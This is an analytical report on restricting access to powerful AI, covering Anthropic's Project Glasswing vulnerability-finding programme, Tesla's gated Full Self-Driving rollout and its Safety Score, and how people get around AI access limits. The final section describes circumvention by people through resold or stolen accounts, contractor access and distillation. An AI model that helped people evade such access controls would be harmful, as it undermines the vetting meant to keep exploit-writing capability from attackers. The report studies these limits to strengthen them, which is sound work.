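All three have to hold, because attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. The best-documented test of the argument is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a "differential access program".

### Project Glasswing

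Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

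By 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it merged the project into the access tiers of its Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic says that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, of which more than 33,000 were high or critical in severity. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that these totals come from a survey of some of the partners, and that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had patched. The true number of flaws found is therefore probably higher, and the number patched is unknown.

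### How long the head start lasted

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that those companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

The first rival may have caught up before Anthropic made this estimate. On 14 May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos Preview at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) disputes that the general-purpose GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners received. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which could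 not show which model was better.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. At the earlier pace of progress, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have been expected around November 2026.

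OpenAI had very probably caught up by September, when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. So at least one rival, and perhaps two, caught up sooner than Anthropic estimated. But the estimate was about "many" companies, and the period Anthropic named has only just begun.

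A rival's model ends defenders' head start only if attackers can use it. OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, kept safeguards against hacking on their public versions. An open-weight model of the same class would be a more serious threat to the head start, but open-weight models were still several months behind closed ones in the AI Security Institute's tests. Defenders therefore probably had the capability at least several months before attackers who had to rely on public models.

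However, Epoch AI's figure of seven months applies mainly to writing exploits. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Reports of high-severity and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding flaws had also jumped. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

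This result is awkward for a programme meant to help defenders, because attackers need exploits more than defenders do. Still, a model that can write an exploit can check that a flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may have helped defenders most in this way.

### Which flaws matter

The flaws that matter to the case for giving defenders access first are those an attacker would otherwise have found and used. The total number of flaws found is a poor measure of how many of these there are.

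Some of the discoveries were clearly important. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to run a convincing fake of a bank's website. With the model's help, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

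But Claude overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared its ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Several AI scanners had already checked curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, before Mythos Preview examined it. The model reported five flaws, and curl's maintainers accepted one, of low severity.

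Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which software flaws to fix first. By November he had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have used two of them (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). He takes this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings of danger, but attackers use only about 1% of flaws in general, and many of these 442 became public only once a patch existed. A dangerous flaw that defenders repaired before anyone attacked it would also count as unused, even though the programme had worked.

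Repairing many flaws may also do little to stop an attacker who needs only one. Suppose defenders have repaired 30% of the flaws that attackers are likely to find in a program, and an attacker finds five, any of which would work if unrepaired. If repairs are independent across flaws, the chance that defenders have repaired all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. If defenders have repaired 90%, the chance is 59%. A head start is most valuable when defenders find nearly everything that attackers will find later. Giving defenders the model that attackers are expected to have should help, because similar models probably find similar flaws.

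That advantage lasts only until a better model arrives. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described attacks that an unreleased internal model devised against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had been Glasswing partners since April. Some of the flaws may have been new, but months of searching with Mythos had evidently not made these products safe from its successor.

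### Why repair is the bottleneck

A discovery protects nobody until it has led to a repair on the machines people use. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, this takes five steps:

1. **Confirm.** Someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is, because the model is sometimes wrong.
2. **Disclose.** They check that no fix exists yet and write a report for the maintainers.
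3. **Write the patch.** The maintainers, often volunteers, work out a repair that does not break anything else.
4. **Ship it.** They test the patch and release it in a new version.
5. **Install it.** Everyone who uses the software updates it, including companies whose own products contain it.

The example below begins with a 26-week head start for defenders. It allows two weeks for writing a patch, which is Anthropic's average for high- and critical-severity flaws. The other durations are invented.

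| Step | Weeks needed | Weeks of head start left |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 4 | 22 |
| Disclose | 2 | 20 |
| Write the patch | 2 | 18 |
| Ship it | 4 | 14 |
| Install it | 8 | 6 |

Defenders finish repairing a flaw found on the first day six weeks before attackers catch up, but a flaw found in the seventh week is still open on some machines when the head start ends. If discoveries come at a steady rate, defenders finish only 23% of the repairs in time. If every step takes one week longer, the figure falls to 4%.

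Queues make this worse. Suppose the model finds 100 flaws a week, but reviewers can confirm only 20. The four later steps take 16 weeks, so only flaws confirmed by week 10 can get through them before the 26-week head start ends. Reviewers will have confirmed 200 by then, about 8% of the 2,600 flaws the model finds during the head start. Because review is the bottleneck, doubling the number of reviewers would double the number of repairs if maintainers could keep up, but doubling the number of flaws found would not protect any more machines.

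Anthropic's scans of open-source projects show a queue of this kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and VulnCheck give the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard and its ledger of individual reports.

| | Late August 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models had found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 5,008 | 6,376 |
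| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Listed in the ledger as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about ten weeks the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while reviewers checked fewer than 1,400. At that rate they would need more than four years to clear the existing backlog, even if the models found nothing else. The backlog is also dangerous because anyone who stole it would have a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws.

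Maintainers are overloaded too. Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that some asked the company to send reports more slowly. By then, Anthropic had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. If the average of two weeks per patch covers only flaws that have already been patched, it may be too low.

Delay also wastes work, because other people may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger listed 1,654 findings as duplicates. Attackers could be finding some of these flaws too.

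Even a finished patch creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack machines still running the old one. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos make delays in updating more dangerous by cutting the time it takes to write an exploit. It has not published figures on how many machines received the patches, although the programme's benefit depends on this.

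### How many flaws the partners repaired

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported VulnCheck's count of 217 repairs as the result of seven months of Glasswing. The German site KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), objects that the count covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

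The count may be too low even for open-source software. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave Anthropic's total as 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 disclosed flaws. Part of the gap between the two counts may come from maintainers who patch a flaw without announcing it, since Anthropic has to search for those patches itself. Maintainers had repaired 12% of the flaws they knew about by the higher count and 4% by the lower.

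Partners probably did better with their own software, because they don't have to report a flaw to strangers and wait. In May, customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker public model, and Anthropic explained their speed the same way. But without figures from most of the partners, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 129,000 flaws are still open. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details of an earlier set of results and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to each partner's total number of repairs.

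Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that the programme's partners had uncovered many flaws, "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Six months had passed by then, the full length of the head start in the example.

Anthropic has since tried to speed up the early steps. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which scans projects for free if their maintainers sign up. The scanner sends them the model's reports without human review, so the reports no longer wait in Anthropic's queue, but the maintainers have to confirm the flaws themselves. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports on their project and confirmed six, all of low severity.

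From January 2027, Anthropic also plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, to deal with a high- or critical-severity flaw before it publishes the details. The shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers. But in the example, writing and shipping a patch takes six weeks, so attackers would have the details almost two weeks before users had the patch.

### A few defenders or many

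OpenAI has taken the opposing view that access should reach many defenders quickly, not only a small group that the developer selects. The delays in repair are a good argument for this. A software company can release a patch, but only someone with access to a hospital's network can install it there or find a forgotten server or badly chosen password. People also repair their own systems faster than other people's, as the Claude Security figures suggest. If older models can already find many of the flaws, a thousand teams with a good model may find more than fifty teams with a slightly better one. Defenders who get no access during the head start will also face the first attacks with no practice using such models.

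Anthropic accepts much of this. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

Its case for starting small is that some repairs protect far more people than others. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, everyone who updates the browser is safer, whereas a hospital that fixes its own server protects only itself and its patients. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A larger group is also harder to vet, and any malicious member could use Mythos Preview to write exploits, the task at which it was furthest ahead. Wider access would also produce more reports for the same overworked volunteers, although this objection does not apply to companies that repair their own code.

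In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a way to let more defenders benefit from the model without direct access to it. Tools run Mythos in the background and return only a fixed kind of result, such as a security alert or a suggested patch. A hospital's staff could get a patch from such a tool but could not ask it for an exploit. However, a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. Someone could submit another organisation's software and keep the results, so the provider still has to check that customers own the code they scan.

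OpenAI and Anthropic have differed less in their practices than in their arguments. OpenAI also started with a small group of security customers when it released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has since opened applications for Mythos to individual researchers. They still disagree mostly about how long the first group should have exclusive access to a model.

In the example, software companies need 12 weeks to confirm a flaw and ship a patch, and their customers then need eight more to install it. It makes sense to give the software companies a short period alone with the model, because customers cannot install a patch until it ships. But customers can look for mistakes in their own networks from the first day, and they need to be ready when the patches arrive. If the whole head start is about six months, a developer that limits access to a small first group for most of that time leaves everyone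 else too little time.

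## Driver assistance: what Tesla's gated rollout showed

Programmes that give cybersecurity defenders early access to AI models are less than a year old. Tesla began restricting a different kind of AI in 2020, when it started choosing which customers could use its driver-assistance software on city streets. Two years later it made the software available to everyone who had paid for it, and US regulators have been examining the software's failures ever since.

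Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions, but the driver must watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, which leaves the driver responsible for everything the car does.

### Two years of restricted access

Tesla gave FSD Beta, its first version for city streets, to a small group of customers in October 2020. About 2,000 drivers had it by the following September, according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. Tesla then added a button to the car's screen that let other US owners who had paid for FSD request the software. To get it, they had to let the car grade their driving and keep a high Safety Score, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a week.

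At first Tesla required a perfect score. It lowered the requirement to 99 within weeks and to 80 by September 2022, then dropped it two months later.

| Date | Who could use FSD Beta | Price of FSD to a new buyer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | A small invited group | $8,000, then $10,000 |
| October 2021 | Drivers with a score of 100, then 99 | $10,000 |
| October 2022 | About 160,000 drivers, with scores down to 80 | $15,000 |
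| November 2022 | Every North American buyer who asked | $15,000 |

Tesla's rollout combined price, a waitlist and tiered access. Customers paid, applied, passed a test of their driving and waited while Tesla admitted them in batches. Tesla capped the number of cars using the software by limiting the size of the batches.

Early in the rollout, few cars had the software, which limited the reach of a faulty update. In October 2021 Tesla released a version that gave false collision warnings and sometimes braked for no reason. It withdrew the update within about a day, and the resulting recall covered fewer than 12,000 cars. Tesla could withdraw it that quickly because it updates its cars over the internet, much as an AI developer can replace a model it hosts.

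Price did less to keep people out than the table suggests. FSD cost $6,000 in mid-2019, and many of the people waiting had bought it before the later increases. From July 2021 Tesla also offered a subscription for $199 a month, so a new customer didn't need $15,000 to apply. Customers had paid for something they could not fully use, which gave Tesla a commercial reason to let them in. When it did, it booked $324 million of their earlier payments as revenue.

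Price now keeps few Tesla buyers from getting FSD. It fell after general release, to $12,000 in 2023 and $8,000 in 2024. Tesla no longer sells FSD outright and charges $99 a month, according to *Tesla FSD Price in 2026* (Hale, 2026). At that rate, $15,000 would pay for more than 12 years. *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* (Stumpf) reports that three-quarters of the cars Tesla delivered in North America last quarter included FSD, up from 55% the quarter before, and that FSD has 1.74 million subscribers worldwide.

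### What the Safety Score measured

The score began as a prediction of how often a driver would crash. Crider (2021), in *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving*, reported that Tesla derived the formula from 6 billion miles driven by its cars. The formula used five inputs, and Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* lists their weights.

The formula starts with 0.683 predicted collisions per million miles. It multiplies this by a fixed factor for each unit of risky driving, then converts the result into a score:

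**Safety Score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions per million miles**

A driver with no risky behaviour scores 100. If 1% of a driver's braking is hard braking, the prediction rises to 0.683 × 1.127, or 0.770, and the score falls to 98. The last column of the table shows the effect of each input on its own.

| Input | How Tesla measured it | Factor per unit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings | Warnings per 1,000 miles | 1.0145 | 2.4 for ten warnings |
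| Hard braking | Percentage of braking time above 0.3g | 1.127 | 2.0 for 1% |
| Aggressive turning | Percentage of turning time above 0.4g | 1.020 | 1.6 for 5% |
| Unsafe following | Percentage of time behind other cars with a gap under one second | 1.0014 | 0.2 for 10% |
| Forced disengagement | Whether the car switched off automatic steering after three ignored warnings | 1.318 | 4.9 |

The formula also shows how much risk Tesla accepted as it lowered the required score. Compared with a driver with a perfect score, a driver who scores 99 has a predicted crash rate 6.5% higher, and one who scores 80 has a predicted rate 2.3 times as high.

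All of this concerns crashes while a person is driving by hand, but FSD users mostly have to supervise. A driver who brakes gently may still stop paying attention once the car is steering itself. Forced disengagement was the only factor that measured attention to an automated system, and it had a modest effect on the score. A driver who ignored three warnings on one day of an otherwise perfect week, with the same mileage each day, would have averaged 99.3, and would have qualified once Tesla lowered the requirement to 99.

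The score also gave people reasons to drive oddly. The original version penalised hard braking even when a traffic light had just turned yellow, so a driver could protect their score by going through the junction. Later versions ignore such braking if the car detects the light. Teslarati reported that several drivers had lost their eligibility because cautious driving had lowered their scores. Tailgating, by contrast, could lower a score by only 1.4 points, because Tesla capped this input at 60%.

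Drivers could raise their scores without driving more safely. Tesla ignored collision warnings that occurred while automatic steering was on, but at first it counted the miles. A driver with ten warnings in 1,000 miles of ordinary driving could add 1,000 miles of automatic steering, halve the warning rate and gain 1.2 points. Version 1.2 of the score stopped counting those miles, according to Tesmanian. The score was also assigned to the car, not the driver, so one member of a household could earn access that another then used.

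Even without such tricks, a week of driving under observation poorly predicts how someone will drive over the following year. People drive more carefully when they are trying to win something, and some are lucky that nobody pulls out in front of them that week.

Tesla once used the score to decide who was safe enough to use FSD, but now uses it mainly for insurance. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes the current version, in which every mile driven with FSD automatically gets a perfect score of 100. A driver who scores 80 by hand can therefore raise their combined score to 90 by using FSD for half their miles.

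### What regulators found

The largest recall of FSD Beta, covering 362,758 vehicles, came less than three months after general release. On 25 January 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, told Tesla it was concerned about four behaviours. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists them: how the cars handled lights that had been yellow for some time, how long they stopped at stop signs, how they adjusted to changing speed limits, and how they drove straight on from turn-only lanes.

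Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars voluntarily. It knew of no injuries or deaths, but it knew of 18 warranty claims from May 2019 to September 2022 that might be related. The earliest came before FSD Beta existed, so the claims are only loosely tied to it, but all 18 came before general release. Tesla started sending out a software fix on 6 March, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*.

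These faults should not have been hard to find, since cars encounter stop signs and yellow lights every day and 160,000 drivers were using the software before general release. But a developer will find only the faults in a pilot that it is willing to count as faults. Tesla described the behaviours as possible breaches of "local traffic laws or customs", whereas NHTSA wrote that the software could let a car "act unsafe around intersections". An earlier recall, in February 2022, involved a feature Tesla had added deliberately, which made test cars roll slowly through some stop signs when no one seemed to be nearby. Tesla removed it only after NHTSA objected.

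NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, in 2021 after 11 crashes involving emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. autoevolution learned from NHTSA that the recall was the first result of that investigation, so it did not come from a review of Tesla's rollout either. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the fix worked.

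Two newer investigations concern FSD itself. In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, which can impair FSD's cameras. FSD is supposed to detect the impairment and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software warned the driver immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla has since developed an update, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

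The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and started work on the update the next day. If Tesla learned of the crash only then, its monitoring had missed a death for seven months. NHTSA also found that Tesla might have reported too few crashes because of limitations in how it labelled its data. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which usually precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

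NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2025, after reports that FSD had driven through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Several took place at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. A small pilot would almost certainly miss a fault that depends on one junction unless one of its drivers lived nearby.

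The investigation also covers whether drivers had time to respond. FSD's safety depends on people catching its mistakes, and some reports describe the car moving into an opposing lane with little notice. Choosing careful drivers does not help much if even they cannot react in time.

Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026. NHTSA closed a separate 2022 investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

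Individual crashes can also look different after investigation. In June 2026 a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further cases. The filings show that one of the systems was reportedly on, which doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

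### Why the rollout produced weak evidence

Tesla released its software to 160,000 drivers over two years, but the way it chose them made it harder to tell whether the software improved safety.

Suppose average drivers crash twice per million miles. A developer selects careful drivers who crash only once per million miles, and its software raises their rate to 1.5. The developer can truthfully report that people using its software have 25% fewer crashes than average, even though the software causes a third of the crashes they do have.

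| Comparison | Crashes per million miles | Apparent effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users against average drivers | 1.5 against 2 | 25% fewer crashes |
| Selected users with and without the software | 1.5 against 1 | 50% more crashes |
| All drivers with and without the software | 3 against 2 | 50% more crashes |

The last row shows the result if the developer believes the first comparison and releases the software to everyone. With 160,000 selected drivers, each driving 10,000 miles a year with the software on, it would already be causing 800 extra crashes a year.

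Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. When Tesla lowered the required score from 100 to 80, it admitted drivers with higher predicted crash rates while it was also changing the software. The new drivers could have caused a rise in crashes, or kept the crash rate flat even as the software improved.

Another difficulty is that a crash rate measures the driver and the software together. If the software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers caught 99% of them, there would be one crash per million miles. If later users caught only 97%, there would be three, even though the software had not changed. The first users of a test version probably watch it closely, but their attention may fade after months without a problem.

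Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized Tesla's safety claims on other grounds in a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They objected that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a count that includes many milder crashes. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. And it attributed a crash to FSD only if the software had been on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steered towards a barrier and the driver took control six seconds before impact, Tesla would count the crash as ordinary driving.

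Tesla has since published a better comparison to support its application for European approval. *Article 39* compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features, which deals with the objection about older cars. It separates the results by type of road and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. But it doesn't account for weather, time of day or traffic, which Tesla acknowledges may influence when drivers turn FSD on.

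Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could alone produce a large difference in crash rates. Suppose that on one type of road, half of all miles are easy, with one crash per million miles, and half are difficult, with three. Suppose also that FSD has no effect on safety, but drivers use it for 80% of the easy miles and 20% of the difficult ones. FSD will have 1.4 crashes per million miles and manual driving will have 2.6, so FSD will appear to prevent 46% of crashes.

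If difficult miles are three times as dangerous as easy ones, drivers' choices about when to use FSD can produce an apparent reduction of at most 67%, even if they use it only on easy miles. Explaining Tesla's best result, a 69% reduction on main urban roads, would require a larger difference in risk, some other bias or a real benefit. A much smaller difference in risk could explain its weakest result, 40% on local streets.

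Evidence against FSD can be biased too. In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), seven former Tesla workers who had labelled video from its cars said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. One said, "We have all seen it fail." They know a lot about how the software fails, but if Tesla mostly showed them clips of things going wrong, they had little basis for judging how often it fails.

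### What a usable comparison would need

In October 2021, more drivers had requested the software than Tesla was ready to admit. Tesla could have run an experiment by admitting a random half of the qualified applicants and comparing their crashes over three months with those of the applicants still waiting.

The experiment would have to count every crash in both groups, including those that happened with the software off. A crash would then count even if the driver took over just before it, and the comparison wouldn't depend on when drivers chose to use FSD. Both groups would need the same definition of a crash, and someone other than Tesla should check the counts against police or insurance records, since a badly damaged car may be unable to send its data.

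Comparing each driver's crashes before and after they got access would be simpler but less reliable. Drivers would have been more careful than usual while trying to qualify, and some would have qualified through luck. Both effects would make the software look worse than it was.

A trial would need about 78 million miles of driving in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one crash per million miles from 1.5. At 1,000 miles per car per month, that would take 26,000 cars per group for three months. Tesla had enough drivers for this by 2022, but the original 2,000 drivers would have needed more than three years. If people used the software for only half their miles, its effect on their total crashes would be smaller, and each group would need 282 million miles. Deaths are roughly a hundred times rarer than crashes at these rates, so a trial of this size could not measure them.

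Regulators cannot calculate a crash rate for Tesla. As the senators point out in their letter, NHTSA collects crash reports but does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven. Without the mileage, 14 crashes could be a high rate or a low one. Tesla also redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information, which the senators say no other company does regularly.

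### Stages set by permits

Tesla could set its own stages because Level 2 software does not need a self-driving permit. California does require permits for cars that drive without human supervision. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or operate such cars on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge fares.

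Waymo, a sister company of Google, began offering rides to invited members of the public in San Francisco in August 2021, with an employee behind the wheel. In late 2022 it got permission to carry the public with nobody in the driver's seat, but not to charge them. From August 2023 it could charge for driverless rides at any hour. It kept a waitlist until June 2024, by which time nearly 300,000 people had signed up. Waymo decided which riders to admit, but it needed permission to remove the safety driver or start charging.

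Waymo has also produced better evidence. Its 2025 comparison covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and the distance was too short to compare deaths, since fewer than one would be expected with human drivers. But no driver chose when to turn the software on or corrected its mistakes. Early riders may have affected where the cars went, but not how well the cars drove.

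Crash comparisons still omit harms that occur without a crash. The senators' letter cites a news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting in 2026, and a delay like that can be fatal.

Cruise, a rival owned mostly by General Motors, went through the same system and lost its permits. In June 2022 it became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but only late at night, in part of the city and at up to 30 miles an hour. In August 2023 it got permission to operate throughout the city at all hours. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

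On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

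The permits did not prevent the accident. More than a year of restricted service had not shown how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath, and California does not appear to have set a maximum crash rate for moving to the next stage. The DMV also relied on Cruise for some of its information. But it could reverse the rollout in a day, and unlike Cruise, it would lose no fare revenue by doing so.

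Tesla is now beginning to release cars without a supervising driver. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). By November Tesla was also selling Cybercabs to private buyers by invitation, with a $299 monthly subscription (TechSpot, *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*, 2026). It has also promised unsupervised FSD in customers' cars next year (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). With no driver supervising these cars, selecting careful drivers will not make them safer, but their crash records should be easier to interpret.

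### What carries over to AI models

An AI developer that vets its users will have the same trouble as Tesla in interpreting its results. If approved security firms rarely misuse a model that refuses fewer requests, that may be because the developer chose honest firms. Their record is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the same access.

Developers can also repeat the Safety Score's mistake of testing applicants on the wrong skill. A certificate in attacking networks shows that someone can do the work by hand, but applicants may also need to supervise an AI agent that does it much faster. A better test would have them run an agent on a practice network and check whether they stop it when it strays out of bounds.

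The comparison doesn't hold for scoring users or cutting off their access. A car has a registration number and can be in only one place at a time, so Tesla could score each one and switch the software off if its driver ignored warnings. A driver would need another car to get a clean score. A model's user can open several accounts and run many agents at once, which makes both scoring and exclusion less effective.

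Drivers and malicious model users also have different motives. Most drivers want to avoid a crash, at least for their own safety, and those who gamed the Safety Score were usually trying to get a product they had paid for. Someone who wants to use a model for an attack intends to harm others, and will behave well for as long as vetting requires. A score based on past conduct is therefore more useful against careless users than against malicious ones.

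Harm from cars is also easier to count than harm from computer break-ins. A serious crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report, and investigators can often establish whether the software was on. The victim of a break-in may not notice it for months and may never learn whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Even a reporting rule as strict as NHTSA's would miss many of these cases, because the company required to report them might not know about them.

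## How people get around access limits, and what the limits are still worth

People can get around an access limit in four main ways. They can use someone else's account, reach the model through a company that already has access, copy the model's abilities into another model, or switch to a model without the limit.

| Route | Limits it defeats | What still has some effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, resold or stolen account | Waitlist, vetted access and staged rollout; price, if the account is stolen | The usage cap on each account |
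| Partner or contractor | Price, waitlist, vetted access and staged rollout | Any cap on the partner's total use |
| Distillation | All five, once the copy exists | Caps and vetting while the copying goes on |
| Rival or open-weight model | All five, if the other model is good enough | The rival's own limits, if it has any |

### Shared, resold and stolen accounts

Sharing an account weakens a limit the least. Five colleagues who share one subscription each pay 80% less, but they also split one usage allowance. A reseller with thousands of accounts gets a separate allowance for each. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a resale network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. If each account were capped at 50,000 requests a month, a network of that size could still send a billion requests a month.

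A usage cap is therefore only as strong as the checks on opening an account. If a developer bans 1% of the network's accounts every day, the reseller needs 200 new ones a day to stay the same size. It can easily get them if an account requires only an email address, but not if each one requires a different passport. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that people setting up false accounts had exploited most often.

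Someone who steals an account gets its owner's permissions, and the owner gets the bill. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using customers' stolen credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI Service and selling access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit like this can shut down a service, but collecting damages from defendants abroad is harder.

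### Access through a contractor

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but a small group of outsiders gained access on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had been using the model ever since and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected.

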